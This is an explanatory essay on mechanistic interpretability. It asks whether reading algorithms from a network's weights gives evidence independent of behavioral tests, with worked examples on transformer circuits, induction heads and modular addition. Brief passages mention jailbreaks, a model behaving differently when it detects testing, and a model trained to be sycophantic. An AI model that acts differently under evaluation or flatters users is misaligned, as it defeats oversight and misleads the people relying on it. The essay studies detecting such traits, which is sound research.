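# Algorithms read from a neural network's weights as evidence, and whether that evidence depends on behavioral tests

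## Weights, behavior and three ways data can enter an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers choose a network's design and training procedure, but training produces the method the network uses, and researchers in this field try to recover that method afterwards. For some small networks, they have worked out the algorithm from the weights, which are the numbers set during training. In a few cases, they have also proved from the weights how often the network gets the right answer.

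A researcher who reads an algorithm from a network's weights may use data in three ways. They may get the idea from watching the network run, check it by running the network again, and need examples to know what the weights refer to. So although this evidence seems different in kind from ordinary testing, in which someone runs a system many times and counts the mistakes, it is hard to say how different it is. The answer matters most for claims that testing handles badly, such as claims about what an AI system is trying to achieve.

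### Inside a network

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers, so text and images must be converted to numbers first. In each layer, the network multiplies, adds and applies a few simple fixed operations. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and the constants it adds. They are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Together with the architecture (the layout of the operations), they determine the output for every possible input. The weights can be inspected without running the network, but the activations, which are the intermediate results for a particular input, exist only during a run.

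One common fixed operation, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone. Two ReLU units are enough for a network that computes the absolute value of a number:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The input weights are 1 and −1, and the output weights are both 1. For an input of −3, the activations are 0 and 3, and the output is 3.

Many networks choose among a fixed set of candidates, such as the possible next words of a text. They output a number for each candidate, called its logit, and the candidate with the highest logit is the network's answer. Raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the sum of the results gives the probabilities. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network's answer is correct. Loss is a finer score that training reduces, and for these networks it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer.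 With two candidates, if the correct one has a logit of 2 and the other has a logit of 0, the correct one gets probability 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the logits are 0.1 and 0, the probability is 0.52 and the loss is 0.64. The network's answer is correct in both cases, so accuracy is the same. Accuracy and loss are normally averages, which mean little without the input distribution, that is, which inputs are included and how often each occurs.

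### What a behavioral test supports

A behavioral test runs a network on chosen inputs and judges it by its outputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the behavioral approach as working from a finite set of inputs and treating the model as a black box. A single wrong answer directly refutes the claim that the network is always right, and success at a task directly shows that the network can do it. But any conclusion about untested inputs is a generalization from the tested ones.

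How far test results generalize depends on how the tester picked the inputs. Suppose a network fails on one input in a thousand, and a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random from the distribution of interest. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%, so 3,000 runs without a failure are decent evidence that failures are rarer than one in a thousand. But a network that fails once in a million inputs would pass the same test 99.7% of the time, and a popular chatbot receives a million inputs quickly. The calculation also no longer applies if inputs in real use come from a different distribution.

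The absolute-value network can illustrate the worst case. Add a third unit, ReLU(*x* − 1000), and subtract twice its activation from the output. The output stays the same for inputs up to 1,000, because the new unit's activation is zero there. For an input of 1,500, the output drops from 1,500 to 500. A tester could try a million numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 and never find a difference between the two networks.

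Barez and colleagues say that behavioral tests can confirm that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. This is true when the tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs, but exhaustive evaluation, which tries every input, is an exception. A network that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 possible inputs, and running them all proves its accuracy, though it doesn't explain the algorithm. Exhaustive evaluation is far from feasible for language models, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word-pieces gives about 10<sup>47</sup> inputs of length ten.

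The claims people most want to make about AI safety tend to cover more inputs than anyone can list. Chris Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives the example "a model will never lie". He notes that machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution, whereas a claim like this concerns the worst case on unfamiliar inputs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has similarly complained that people can discover jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, only by stumbling on them in practice. He hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to block jailbreaks systematically.

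### The hope for evidence of another kind

A mechanistic account describes the algorithm a network carries out, in terms of its parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of producing one into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and check the hypotheses. In the absolute-value network, one unit passes positive numbers through, the other flips the sign of negative ones, and the output adds the two results. This account can be checked with algebra. If *x* is zero or more, the output is *x* + 0, and if *x* is negative, the output is 0 + (−*x*). These two cases cover every number, so the check doesn't require running the network.

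This is weight-based evidence, meaning support for a claim that comes from analyzing the weights instead of generalizing over observed runs. It would also have exposed the doctored network at once, because the extra unit and its −1000 are sitting there in the weights. (In a network with billions of weights, of course, finding the odd unit out is the entire difficulty.)

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied circuits, small groups of connected parts inside a larger network. They observed that for a small enough circuit, statements about its behavior become questions of mathematical reasoning. These statements are much narrower than statements about a whole model, but they thought that with enough effort the large statements might break down into small ones. In *Interpretability*, a topic prompt for a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah described the practical goal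 as turning trained networks back into algorithms people can understand, so that auditors can catch safety problems nobody anticipated. He has also said that the route from small circuits to a claim that a large model will never do something is speculative.

Some analyses called "mechanistic", however, do depend on running the model. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it involves interventions on the model's internals. The most familiar intervention is ablation, which means removing part of the network, or replacing its activations, and seeing what changes. Sharkey and colleagues point out that such an intervention typically requires running the model. It is an experiment on inputs that somebody selected, and its result generalizes to other inputs on the same basis as any test result.

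*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that researchers can often extract information from a network's activations that the network doesn't use. Ablation, which removes the information, is one way to test whether the network uses it. The paper also warns that an effect on the output shows that a part matters but not what it does, since several accounts of the part may predict the same effect. A small effect doesn't prove that a part was idle, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one.

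### Discovery, validation and meaning

Data from running a network can enter an explanation of it at three different places, and a lock can illustrate the differences. Trying keys in the lock corresponds to behavioral testing. A locksmith can instead take out the cylinder and look at the pins, which are small metal rods, each made of two pieces. The cylinder turns when a key lifts the pins so that the joints between their pieces line up. By measuring the pins, the locksmith can work out the shape of the key without having seen one.

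Discovery is how someone arrives at an explanation. For example, a locksmith might suspect the third pin because a key almost turned. Validation is the justification for believing the explanation. The locksmith could test it by cutting a key to the measured heights and trying it, or could argue from the geometry alone that a key of this shape must line up the joints. Meaning is what the parts stand for. The pins determine which key turns the cylinder, but the locksmith has to look at the door to learn whether the lock guards a medicine cabinet or a broom cupboard.

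Locks can also have a counterpart to the hidden third unit. In a building with a master key, some pins in each lock have an extra joint, so a second key also opens it. A tenant could try spare keys for years without finding that second key, but anyone who opens the cylinder can see the extra pieces. With five pins and ten possible heights for each, there are 100,000 possible keys, and trying them all would also reveal the master key, without any understanding of how the pins work.

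In research on neural networks, data has often entered explanations in all three ways. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that certain units in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves. Four of them rest on running the network. The authors generated images to excite the units as strongly as possible, looked up the photographs that excited them most, drew artificial curves, and rotated pictures to see when one unit stopped responding and its neighbor started. The other three concern the weights: the connections into the units form a recognizable curve-detecting algorithm, later units use the curve detectors in sensible ways, and a version with hand-set weights does much the same job. Even this last argument depends on running the handmade version, which supports the account only because it responds like the original.

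An explanation's dependence on data is easiest to overlook when it assigns meaning to features. Olah and colleagues say that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights", but only if one already understands the features the weights connect. The weights into a curve detector make sense as an algorithm because the units they come from respond to lines and simpler curves, which researchers know partly by looking at what excites those units. Olah and colleagues also did not understand the role of many smaller weights, and they could not fully rule out that some rare stimulus other than a curve activates the curve detectors. What an account leaves unexplained in this way is its residual.

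In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that has causal effects, from its content, the thing in the world it represents. The weights determine how vehicles affect one another. How content is determined is an old and open question, and the possible answers they mention include a vehicle's relation to inputs from the environment and its relation to behavior. If either is right, content can't be derived from the weights without facts about what the inputs and outputs are. Those facts are trivial for a network that adds whole numbers, because its designer has a list of which number each input stands for, but they are most of the problem for a unit that supposedly represents deception.

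Standards for validating explanations also rely mostly on predictions. For Sharkey and colleagues, validation means checking whether a hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require a valid explanation to refer to real entities inside the model, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. They also recognize some merits that don't depend on the data, such as how precisely an explanation specifies what one should expect to observe. Those merits help in choosing between explanations, but a precise prediction can still be wrong. A proof is the clearest case of validating an explanation without running the network, but proofs are so far rare.

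### Three meanings of "independent of behavior"

Someone who says that an account of a network doesn't depend on behavior could be making any of these claims:

1. Researchers found the account without running the network.
2. Researchers accept the account without running the network.
3. The account is about something other than what the network does.

None of them implies another, and running them together causes a good deal of confusion.

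Finding an account without running the network is the least important of the three. Mathematicians often guess a theorem from computed examples, and this doesn't weaken the proof. Likewise, if a researcher first noticed the absolute-value pattern by feeding in −3 and getting 3, the two lines of algebra are still valid.

With a proof of accuracy, we can accept an account without running the network, which is a much stronger property. But such a proof still establishes a fact about outputs. The algebra shows that the network returns the absolute value of every number, which is a claim about behavior. The proof establishes the same kind of claim as a test, but for all inputs rather than some, which is a large gain.

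Conversely, claims about a network's internal steps, such as "This unit carries the negative inputs", are often supported by ablations, each of which involves running the network. This is a legitimate way to support them. *On the nature of explanations offered by network science* (2019), a neuroscience paper, also distinguishes a mechanistic explanation from the source of the evidence for it, and argues that correlations can support such an explanation as well as experiments that show a part to be necessary.

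These differences matter for goals because two systems with different goals can act alike on every test anyone gives them. Santos-Grueiro (2026) states formally in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if two hypotheses about a model's alignment predict the same observations under a given test procedure, no rule based on those observations can separate them, even if they predict very different actions elsewhere. According to the paper, the problem is worse when the model detects signs that it is being tested. To attribute a goal from the weights, researchers would need an account of something other than outputs, and they would have to establish what the relevant internal parts mean.

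## Attention-only transformers: reading token tables from matrix products

Researchers usually study transformers, the networks behind most language models, by giving them text and recording what happens inside. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made the first systematic attempt to read transformers from their weights instead. They multiplied together the weight matrices of very small transformers until the rows and columns of the results stood for words. This worked well for a model with one layer, but with two layers they had to run the model on text.

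### From weights to tables

A transformer receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding matrix turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to those numbers at each position. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the total into a logit for each possible next token.

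Ordinary transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information from one position to another, and MLP layers, which work on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers. Each attention layer consists of heads, typically 12 in their models, that operate in parallel. At each position, a head spreads its attention over the tokens so far and adds information from them to the residual stream.

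Write the token at position *i* as *t<sub>i</sub>*, a column of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. Its embedding is *W<sub>E</sub>t<sub>i</sub>*. Let *A<sub>ij</sub>* be the share of attention that a head at position *i* gives to position *j*, and let *W<sub>OV</sub>* be the product of the head's output and value matrices, which determine what it adds. The logits are the unembedding matrix *W<sub>U</sub>* times the total, and multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each path through the model:

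$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij} \left(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\right) t_j$$

The attention shares come from scores, which also depend on a product of weight matrices:

$$s^h_{ij} = t_i^\top \left(W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E\right) t_j$$

Here *W<sub>QK</sub>* combines the head's query and key matrices and includes a constant scaling factor. The scores become shares the same way logits become probabilities.

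The first term of the logits, the direct path, depends only on the current token. It can hold facts such as "Obama" often following "Barack". Each of the bracketed matrices is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The one in the scores is the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The one in the logits is its OV circuit, which determines how an attended token changes the prediction. A large QK entry and a large OV entry for the same source token make a skip-trigram, a pattern of the form "source … current next". (This version leaves out position. Some heads in the real models mainly attend to particular relative positions, such as the previous token.)

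Consider a vocabulary of "the", "cat" and "dog", with a residual stream of two numbers. The embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the unembedding rows are (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The model has one head:

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

These numbers don't look like anything much. The products are easier to read:

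| Source token | Score when the current token is "the" | Effect on "the" | Effect on "cat" | Effect on "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

When the current token is "the", the head attends to an earlier "cat" or "dog" more than to "the" itself, and it raises the logit of whichever animal it finds. In the text "cat the", the attention scores are 0 for "cat" and −3 for "the", so "cat" gets 95% of the attention. The head then adds 1.9 to the logit of "cat" and subtracts 1.9 from that of "dog". The direct path adds −2 to the logit of "the" and 0 to those of both animals. The model therefore gives "cat" a probability of 96%, compared with 47% if we delete the head. We can read the skip-trigrams "cat … the cat" and "dog … the dog" off the table without running the model on either text.

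### What the real tables contain

Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models used a very large part of their capacity for this kind of copying. Some of it depends on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, handles spaces. The name "Ralph" is one token when it has a space before it, but without the space it is split into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

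Another skip-trigram is "Israel … K" followed by "nes", which makes sense only to someone who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling skip-trigrams into a search engine. So even in the cleanest case, readers need information from outside the weights to understand the account. They need the tokenizer's list to name the rows and columns, and general knowledge to explain an entry.

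The tables also reveal mistakes. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit must make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit must make "keep" raise both "mind" and "bay". But the OV effect of "keep" doesn't depend on which token attends to it. If "in" and "at" each give "keep" half of their attention, and the OV entries for "mind" and "bay" are both 4, the head adds 2 to both logits in both contexts. So it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw these errors, which they call skip-trigram bugs.

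This is a real prediction of odd behavior from weights, and a tester would have had little reason to try "keep … in bay". But it covers only one head's contribution, which the direct path from "in" could cancel by lowering the logit for "bay". Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much these bugs worsen the model's predictions.

### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

With about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model to understanding a large database, because a person can know how either one works without being able to keep its contents in their head. They therefore looked for a way to tell from a single number whether a head copies.

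The researchers used eigenvalues to measure how much a head copies tokens. If multiplying a table *M* by a combination of tokens *v* gives λ*v*, then *v* is an eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue. When λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. In the toy model, "cat minus dog" is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4, and the other eigenvalues are zero. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, which agreed with the researchers' inspection of the tables. The calculation takes little computation because an algebraic identity reduces it to finding the eigenvalues of a 64-by-64 matrix.

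But positive eigenvalues don't prove that every token promotes itself. This table for two tokens, with sources as columns and outputs as rows, has eigenvalues 1 and 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second token still lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues say that such a matrix copies "on average" and treat the statistic as strong evidence rather than proof. They were also unsure what counts as copying. In somewhat larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verbs but doesn't repeat any token.

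### Two layers and induction heads

A second-layer head receives a residual stream that already includes the first-layer heads' outputs. These outputs can affect its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. In small two-layer models, composition mostly served to build induction heads, their name for heads that continue a sequence that has occurred before.

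Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and, later, A again. At B, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and adds information about A to the residual stream. At the second A, the induction head's QK circuit matches the current token against this information, so the head attends to B. Its OV circuit then copies B into the prediction. A one-layer model can't do this in general, because its attention scores depend on which token is at a position and not on what came before it.

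Elhage and colleagues found the heads involved partly from the weights. For K-composition between a first-layer head *h*<sub>1</sub> and a second-layer head *h*<sub>2</sub>, they measured the size of the product of the relevant matrices, relative to the sizes of the matrices themselves:

$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK} W^{h_1}_{OV} \rVert}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK} \rVert \; \lVert W^{h_1}_{OV} \rVert}$$

Several second-layer heads had large composition scores with one first-layer head. To see what these second-layer heads were doing, the researchers displayed their attention on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. They then tried random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. Finally, they checked their account of the heads against the weights. If it is right, the OV circuit should copy,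 and the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head should match identical tokens. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both. The researchers had picked these heads for their large composition scores, but a large score doesn't make eigenvalues positive, so the check isn't circular.

They needed text for a reason that the algebra makes plain. K-composition adds this term to a second-layer score:

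$$\sum_k A^{h_1}_{jk}\; t_i^\top \left(W_E^\top W^{h_2}_{QK} W^{h_1}_{OV} W_E\right) t_k$$

The matrix in brackets is another token table, but the first layer's attention shares, *A<sub>jk</sub>*, depend on the text. If the first-layer head always attends to the previous token, only *k* = *j* − 1 matters, and the table is enough to work out where the second-layer head attends. Induction heads can be read this way because the first-layer head's attention pattern is nearly constant across texts. If that pattern varied from text to text, we could not tell from the table alone where the second-layer head attends.

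Elhage and colleagues also used text to decide which paths to leave out of their analysis. They ran the model repeatedly with stored attention patterns to remove the paths that pass through the OV circuits of two heads in succession. Removing them had little effect on the average loss on their text, so they left those paths out.

They later found that a bug in their software had distorted the diagram of composition scores. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic account of induction still held, but the model contained more composition than they had reported.

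### MLP layers, normalization and depth

MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Their units apply a nonlinear function, so one can't get a token table by multiplying their weight matrices. One can read less than the remaining third this way, because many attention heads exchange information with MLP layers.

Layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, causes a subtler problem. Most of the operation can be folded into the neighboring weights, but not the division by the standard deviation of the stream's values, which changes with the input. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) converted its models to work without layer normalization before analyzing their weights.

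The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. With 12 heads per layer, a path can go through any one of the heads or skip the layer, which makes 13 options per layer and 169 paths through two layers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 13<sup>12</sup> paths, or about 23 trillion, without counting its MLP layers. It also isn't certain that heads are the right units, because *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports components of attention weights that typically span several heads. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use the same expansion to analyze a network that finds the largest number. That network has only one layer and one head, so neither problem arises.

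### Larger models

The first attention layer of a large model can still be analyzed from its weights. Its input at each position is one token embedding plus one position embedding, so the divisor for normalization can be computed in advance. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) used this to split GPT-2's first-layer attention scores into six terms, according to whether they involve tokens, positions or both. In one head, the two tokens out of 50,257 with the highest scores from "iens" were " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The position terms favored nearby tokens. Together, these effects would help the model reassemble words that the tokenizer had split.

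To find out which heads do this most, Kamoda and colleagues compared the scores with counts of token pairs in web text. The best head reached 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also ran the model to check whether heads attended more to nearby tokens, as predicted. The same head behaved much as expected from the position terms, but another did not, because its tendency to attend to identical tokens outweighed the effect of position.

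Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoided the problem of attention patterns by studying only OV tables. They examined every head in six language models with up to 70 billion parameters. To score a head on a relation such as country to capital, they took a list of pairs and counted how often the capital was among the tokens the head promoted most for its country. These scores correlated at 0.85 with the heads' actual outputs in one Llama model. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, removing the heads they had identified cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%.

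That is impressive for a method that leaves out most of the network. But the researchers chose the relations and supplied the pairs, and the tables can represent only operations that map single tokens to single tokens. Elhelo and Geva found fewer interpretable heads in early layers, possibly because the residual stream there doesn't yet correspond to output words.

Composition between layers remains harder to read. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, point out that a few large directions can dominate the original composition score, so they instead measured how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those another reads from. In a two-layer model, this measure identified both links from previous-token heads to the top induction head, whereas the original score clearly showed only one.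 The links were found from the weights, but the heads were labeled "previous-token" and "induction" based on their behavior. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) simplifies the weights by projecting them onto a small set of directions that theory picks out, and then drops the directions that don't affect performance, a step that requires running the model.

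*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tested how much an analyst can learn from a network's weights without running it. The analyst, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5, received the middle layers of three small transformers trained on Python code, romanized Japanese and English, without their embeddings or unembeddings. Claude could compute with the weights but not run the networks. It formed QK and OV products and calculated composition scores, and its answers included the correct induction head in all 15 attempts. It always missed one of the Python model's two previous-token heads, having concluded that such heads must be in the first layer. It also could not identify the training language from these weights, and answered "English" all 15 times.

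In another experiment, Kundu did provide the embedding and the vocabulary. Claude had to say which of two versions of a small Gemma model was sycophantic, meaning it had been trained to repeat the answer a user suggested. Claude was right in all six attempts, across three pairs of models, by measuring how strongly late heads copied answer labels such as "A" and "B". It limited its confidence to 70–75% because an honest model also has to output a label. The OV tables showed which model copied labels more strongly, but Claude could take this as a sign of sycophancy only because it already knew from the question that one of the two was sycophantic.

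## Modular addition: a trigonometric algorithm and its rivals

Token tables can't describe MLP layers. Researchers have made the most progress in understanding these layers in small networks that do addition modulo *p*, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by *p*. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does this addition for *p* = 113.

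This network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can easily check its outputs, and claims about its activations, on every input. Even so, later papers have described different algorithms in very similar networks, and researchers still disagree about how different those algorithms are.

### Adding by rotation

The network has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 units. It reads the tokens *a*, *b* and "=", and outputs a logit for each possible sum. Each number is a separate token, so the input doesn't show that 5 is next to 6. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs. It soon memorized those, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the training data to get the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and the paper's main aim was to explain it.

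In the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, each number is an angle. For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, and place the number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*. Going up by *p* leads back to the same point, so adding angles amounts to adding modulo *p*. There are three steps:

1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*):

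$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output weights compute a score for each candidate answer *c*, and add up the scores from several frequencies:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. Step 3 needs only multiplication by fixed numbers such as cos(*wc*), which any weight matrix can do. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

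If *p* = 7, *k* = 1, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the right answer is 1. Step 1 gives (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, which are the coordinates of 1 on the circle. In step 3, the answer 1 scores 1, and its neighbors 0 and 2 each score 0.62.

With *p* = 113, a single frequency gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

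### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Most of the evidence relies on the Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. The table sorts the main findings of Nanda and colleagues by where they came from. "Variance" means the share of the variation that a formula accounts for.

| Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| The embedding has sizable waves at only 6 of 56 frequencies, and later layers make real use of 5 | Weight inspection |
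| Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the 5 frequencies, reproduce the map from MLP units to logits with an error below 0.55% | Weight inspection |
| In each head, a single wave fits the attention scores of the 113 numbers (92–99% of variance) | Weight inspection |
| Attention, MLP activations and logits all vary periodically with *a* and *b* | Activations over all inputs |
| In 433 of the 512 MLP units, products of waves at one frequency explain over 85% of variance | Activations over all inputs |
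| Along the ten directions that the output weights use, MLP activations match the cosine or sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) (93–98% of variance) | Activations over all inputs, along directions from the weights |
| Five terms of the form cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) explain 95% of variance in the logits | Activations over all inputs |
| Replacing the 433 units with their fitted formulas raises the loss by 3% and leaves accuracy unchanged | Ablation |
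| Removing any one of the 5 frequencies from the logits hurts performance, while removing everything else cuts the loss by 70% | Ablation |
| Keeping only the ten directions of MLP output halves the loss, while removing them raises it to 5.27, worse than guessing | Ablation |

Weight inspection explains the two ends of the network well and much of the attention layer. The attending token is always "=", so each head's QK circuit reduces to 113 scores, one per number. The head divides its attention between *a* and *b* according to the difference between their scores. In two of the heads, the OV circuit carries mainly the same frequency as the scores. Multiplying the attention by what the head copies then gives the products of waves that step 2 needs. The other two heads seem only to amplify the embedding.

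For the MLP, the evidence comes from activations and ablations. Fitting a formula to a unit on all 12,769 inputs describes the unit's output without showing how the weights produce it. The ablations confirm that the fitted parts produce the network's performance, but they also show that the account is an idealization. Replacing the network's logits with the five fitted terms lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> to 4.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, whereas an exact description would have left it unchanged. The network's logits therefore contain something beyond the fitted terms that slightly raises the loss.

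Even the findings from weights depend on knowing what the tokens mean. A Fourier transform of the embedding reveals waves only if the rows are in numerical order, which comes from the designer's list of tokens; in a random order, the waves would look like noise. Four more networks with different random starting weights gave similar results, though each had its own set of three or four frequencies.

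### Writing the weights by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, approached the problem from the other side and wrote down weights that solve it. Gromov's network has no attention, and its hidden units square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Each unit has one frequency. Its input weights are cos(*wa* + φ<sub>1</sub>) and cos(*wb* + φ<sub>2</sub>), and its output weight for the answer *c* is cos(*wc* + φ<sub>3</sub>). The phases φ shift the waves sideways. Multiplying out one unit's contribution gives

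$$\left(\cos(wa+\varphi_1)+\cos(wb+\varphi_2)\right)^2\cos(wc+\varphi_3)=\tfrac12\cos\left(w(a+b-c)+\varphi_1+\varphi_2-\varphi_3\right)+\text{other waves}$$

Gromov picks φ<sub>1</sub> and φ<sub>2</sub> at random and sets φ<sub>3</sub> = φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub>. This removes the phases from the term shown but leaves a random phase in every other term. Across many units, the terms without a phase add up while the others mostly cancel. The sum of the remaining terms over all frequencies peaks at the right answer and is close to zero elsewhere. The cancellation improves with the number of units, so a wide enough network makes no mistakes.

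This argument does not require running the network, but it is about handmade weights. To see whether it also applied to trained networks, Gromov measured their phases and found that φ<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> − φ<sub>3</sub> was usually close to zero. The trained networks also needed fewer units than the handmade one, because training arranges the phases so that the unwanted waves cancel better than they would with random phases.

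Later work has reduced the differences between the handmade and trained networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that similar cosine weights also work with ReLU units, with probability approaching 1 as the network gets wider.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with 512 units for *p* = 23, and a single cosine fitted each unit's weights almost perfectly. Within each unit, both inputs have the same phase, and the output phase is twice that phase, as Gromov's condition requires. Within each frequency, the units' phases are spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel. He and colleagues proved this cancellation for squaring units, although their experiments mainly used ReLU. The cancellation is incomplete because the shared input phase also leaves smaller peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*.

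### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers for *p* = 59. One had ordinary attention. The other always gave equal attention to every token, so it could not use attention to multiply. Both learned to place the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the clock, and they concluded that the equal-attention network used a different one, the pizza.

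In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac12\left(\cos wa+\cos wb,\ \sin wa+\sin wb\right)=\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, so the MLP has to double the angle. If the cosine in front is negative, the average lies on the opposite side of the center. This does no harm, since doubling turns the extra 180° into a full circle. The MLP can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is approximately cos 2*t*, and two ReLU units are enough for an absolute value. The distance from the center survives the doubling, so it appears in the logits:

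$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

In the example with *p* = 7, the numbers 3 and 5 are at 154° and 257°. Their average position is (−0.56, −0.27), which is 0.62 from the center at an angle of 206°. Doubling the angle gives 411°, or 51°, the angle of the number 1. The extra factor is |cos(2π/7)|, which is also 0.62. The table also includes 2 and 6, which have the same sum but a factor of only 0.22.

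| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, either pair | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Pizza, 3 + 5 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.39 | −0.14 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.14 |
| Pizza, 2 + 6 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

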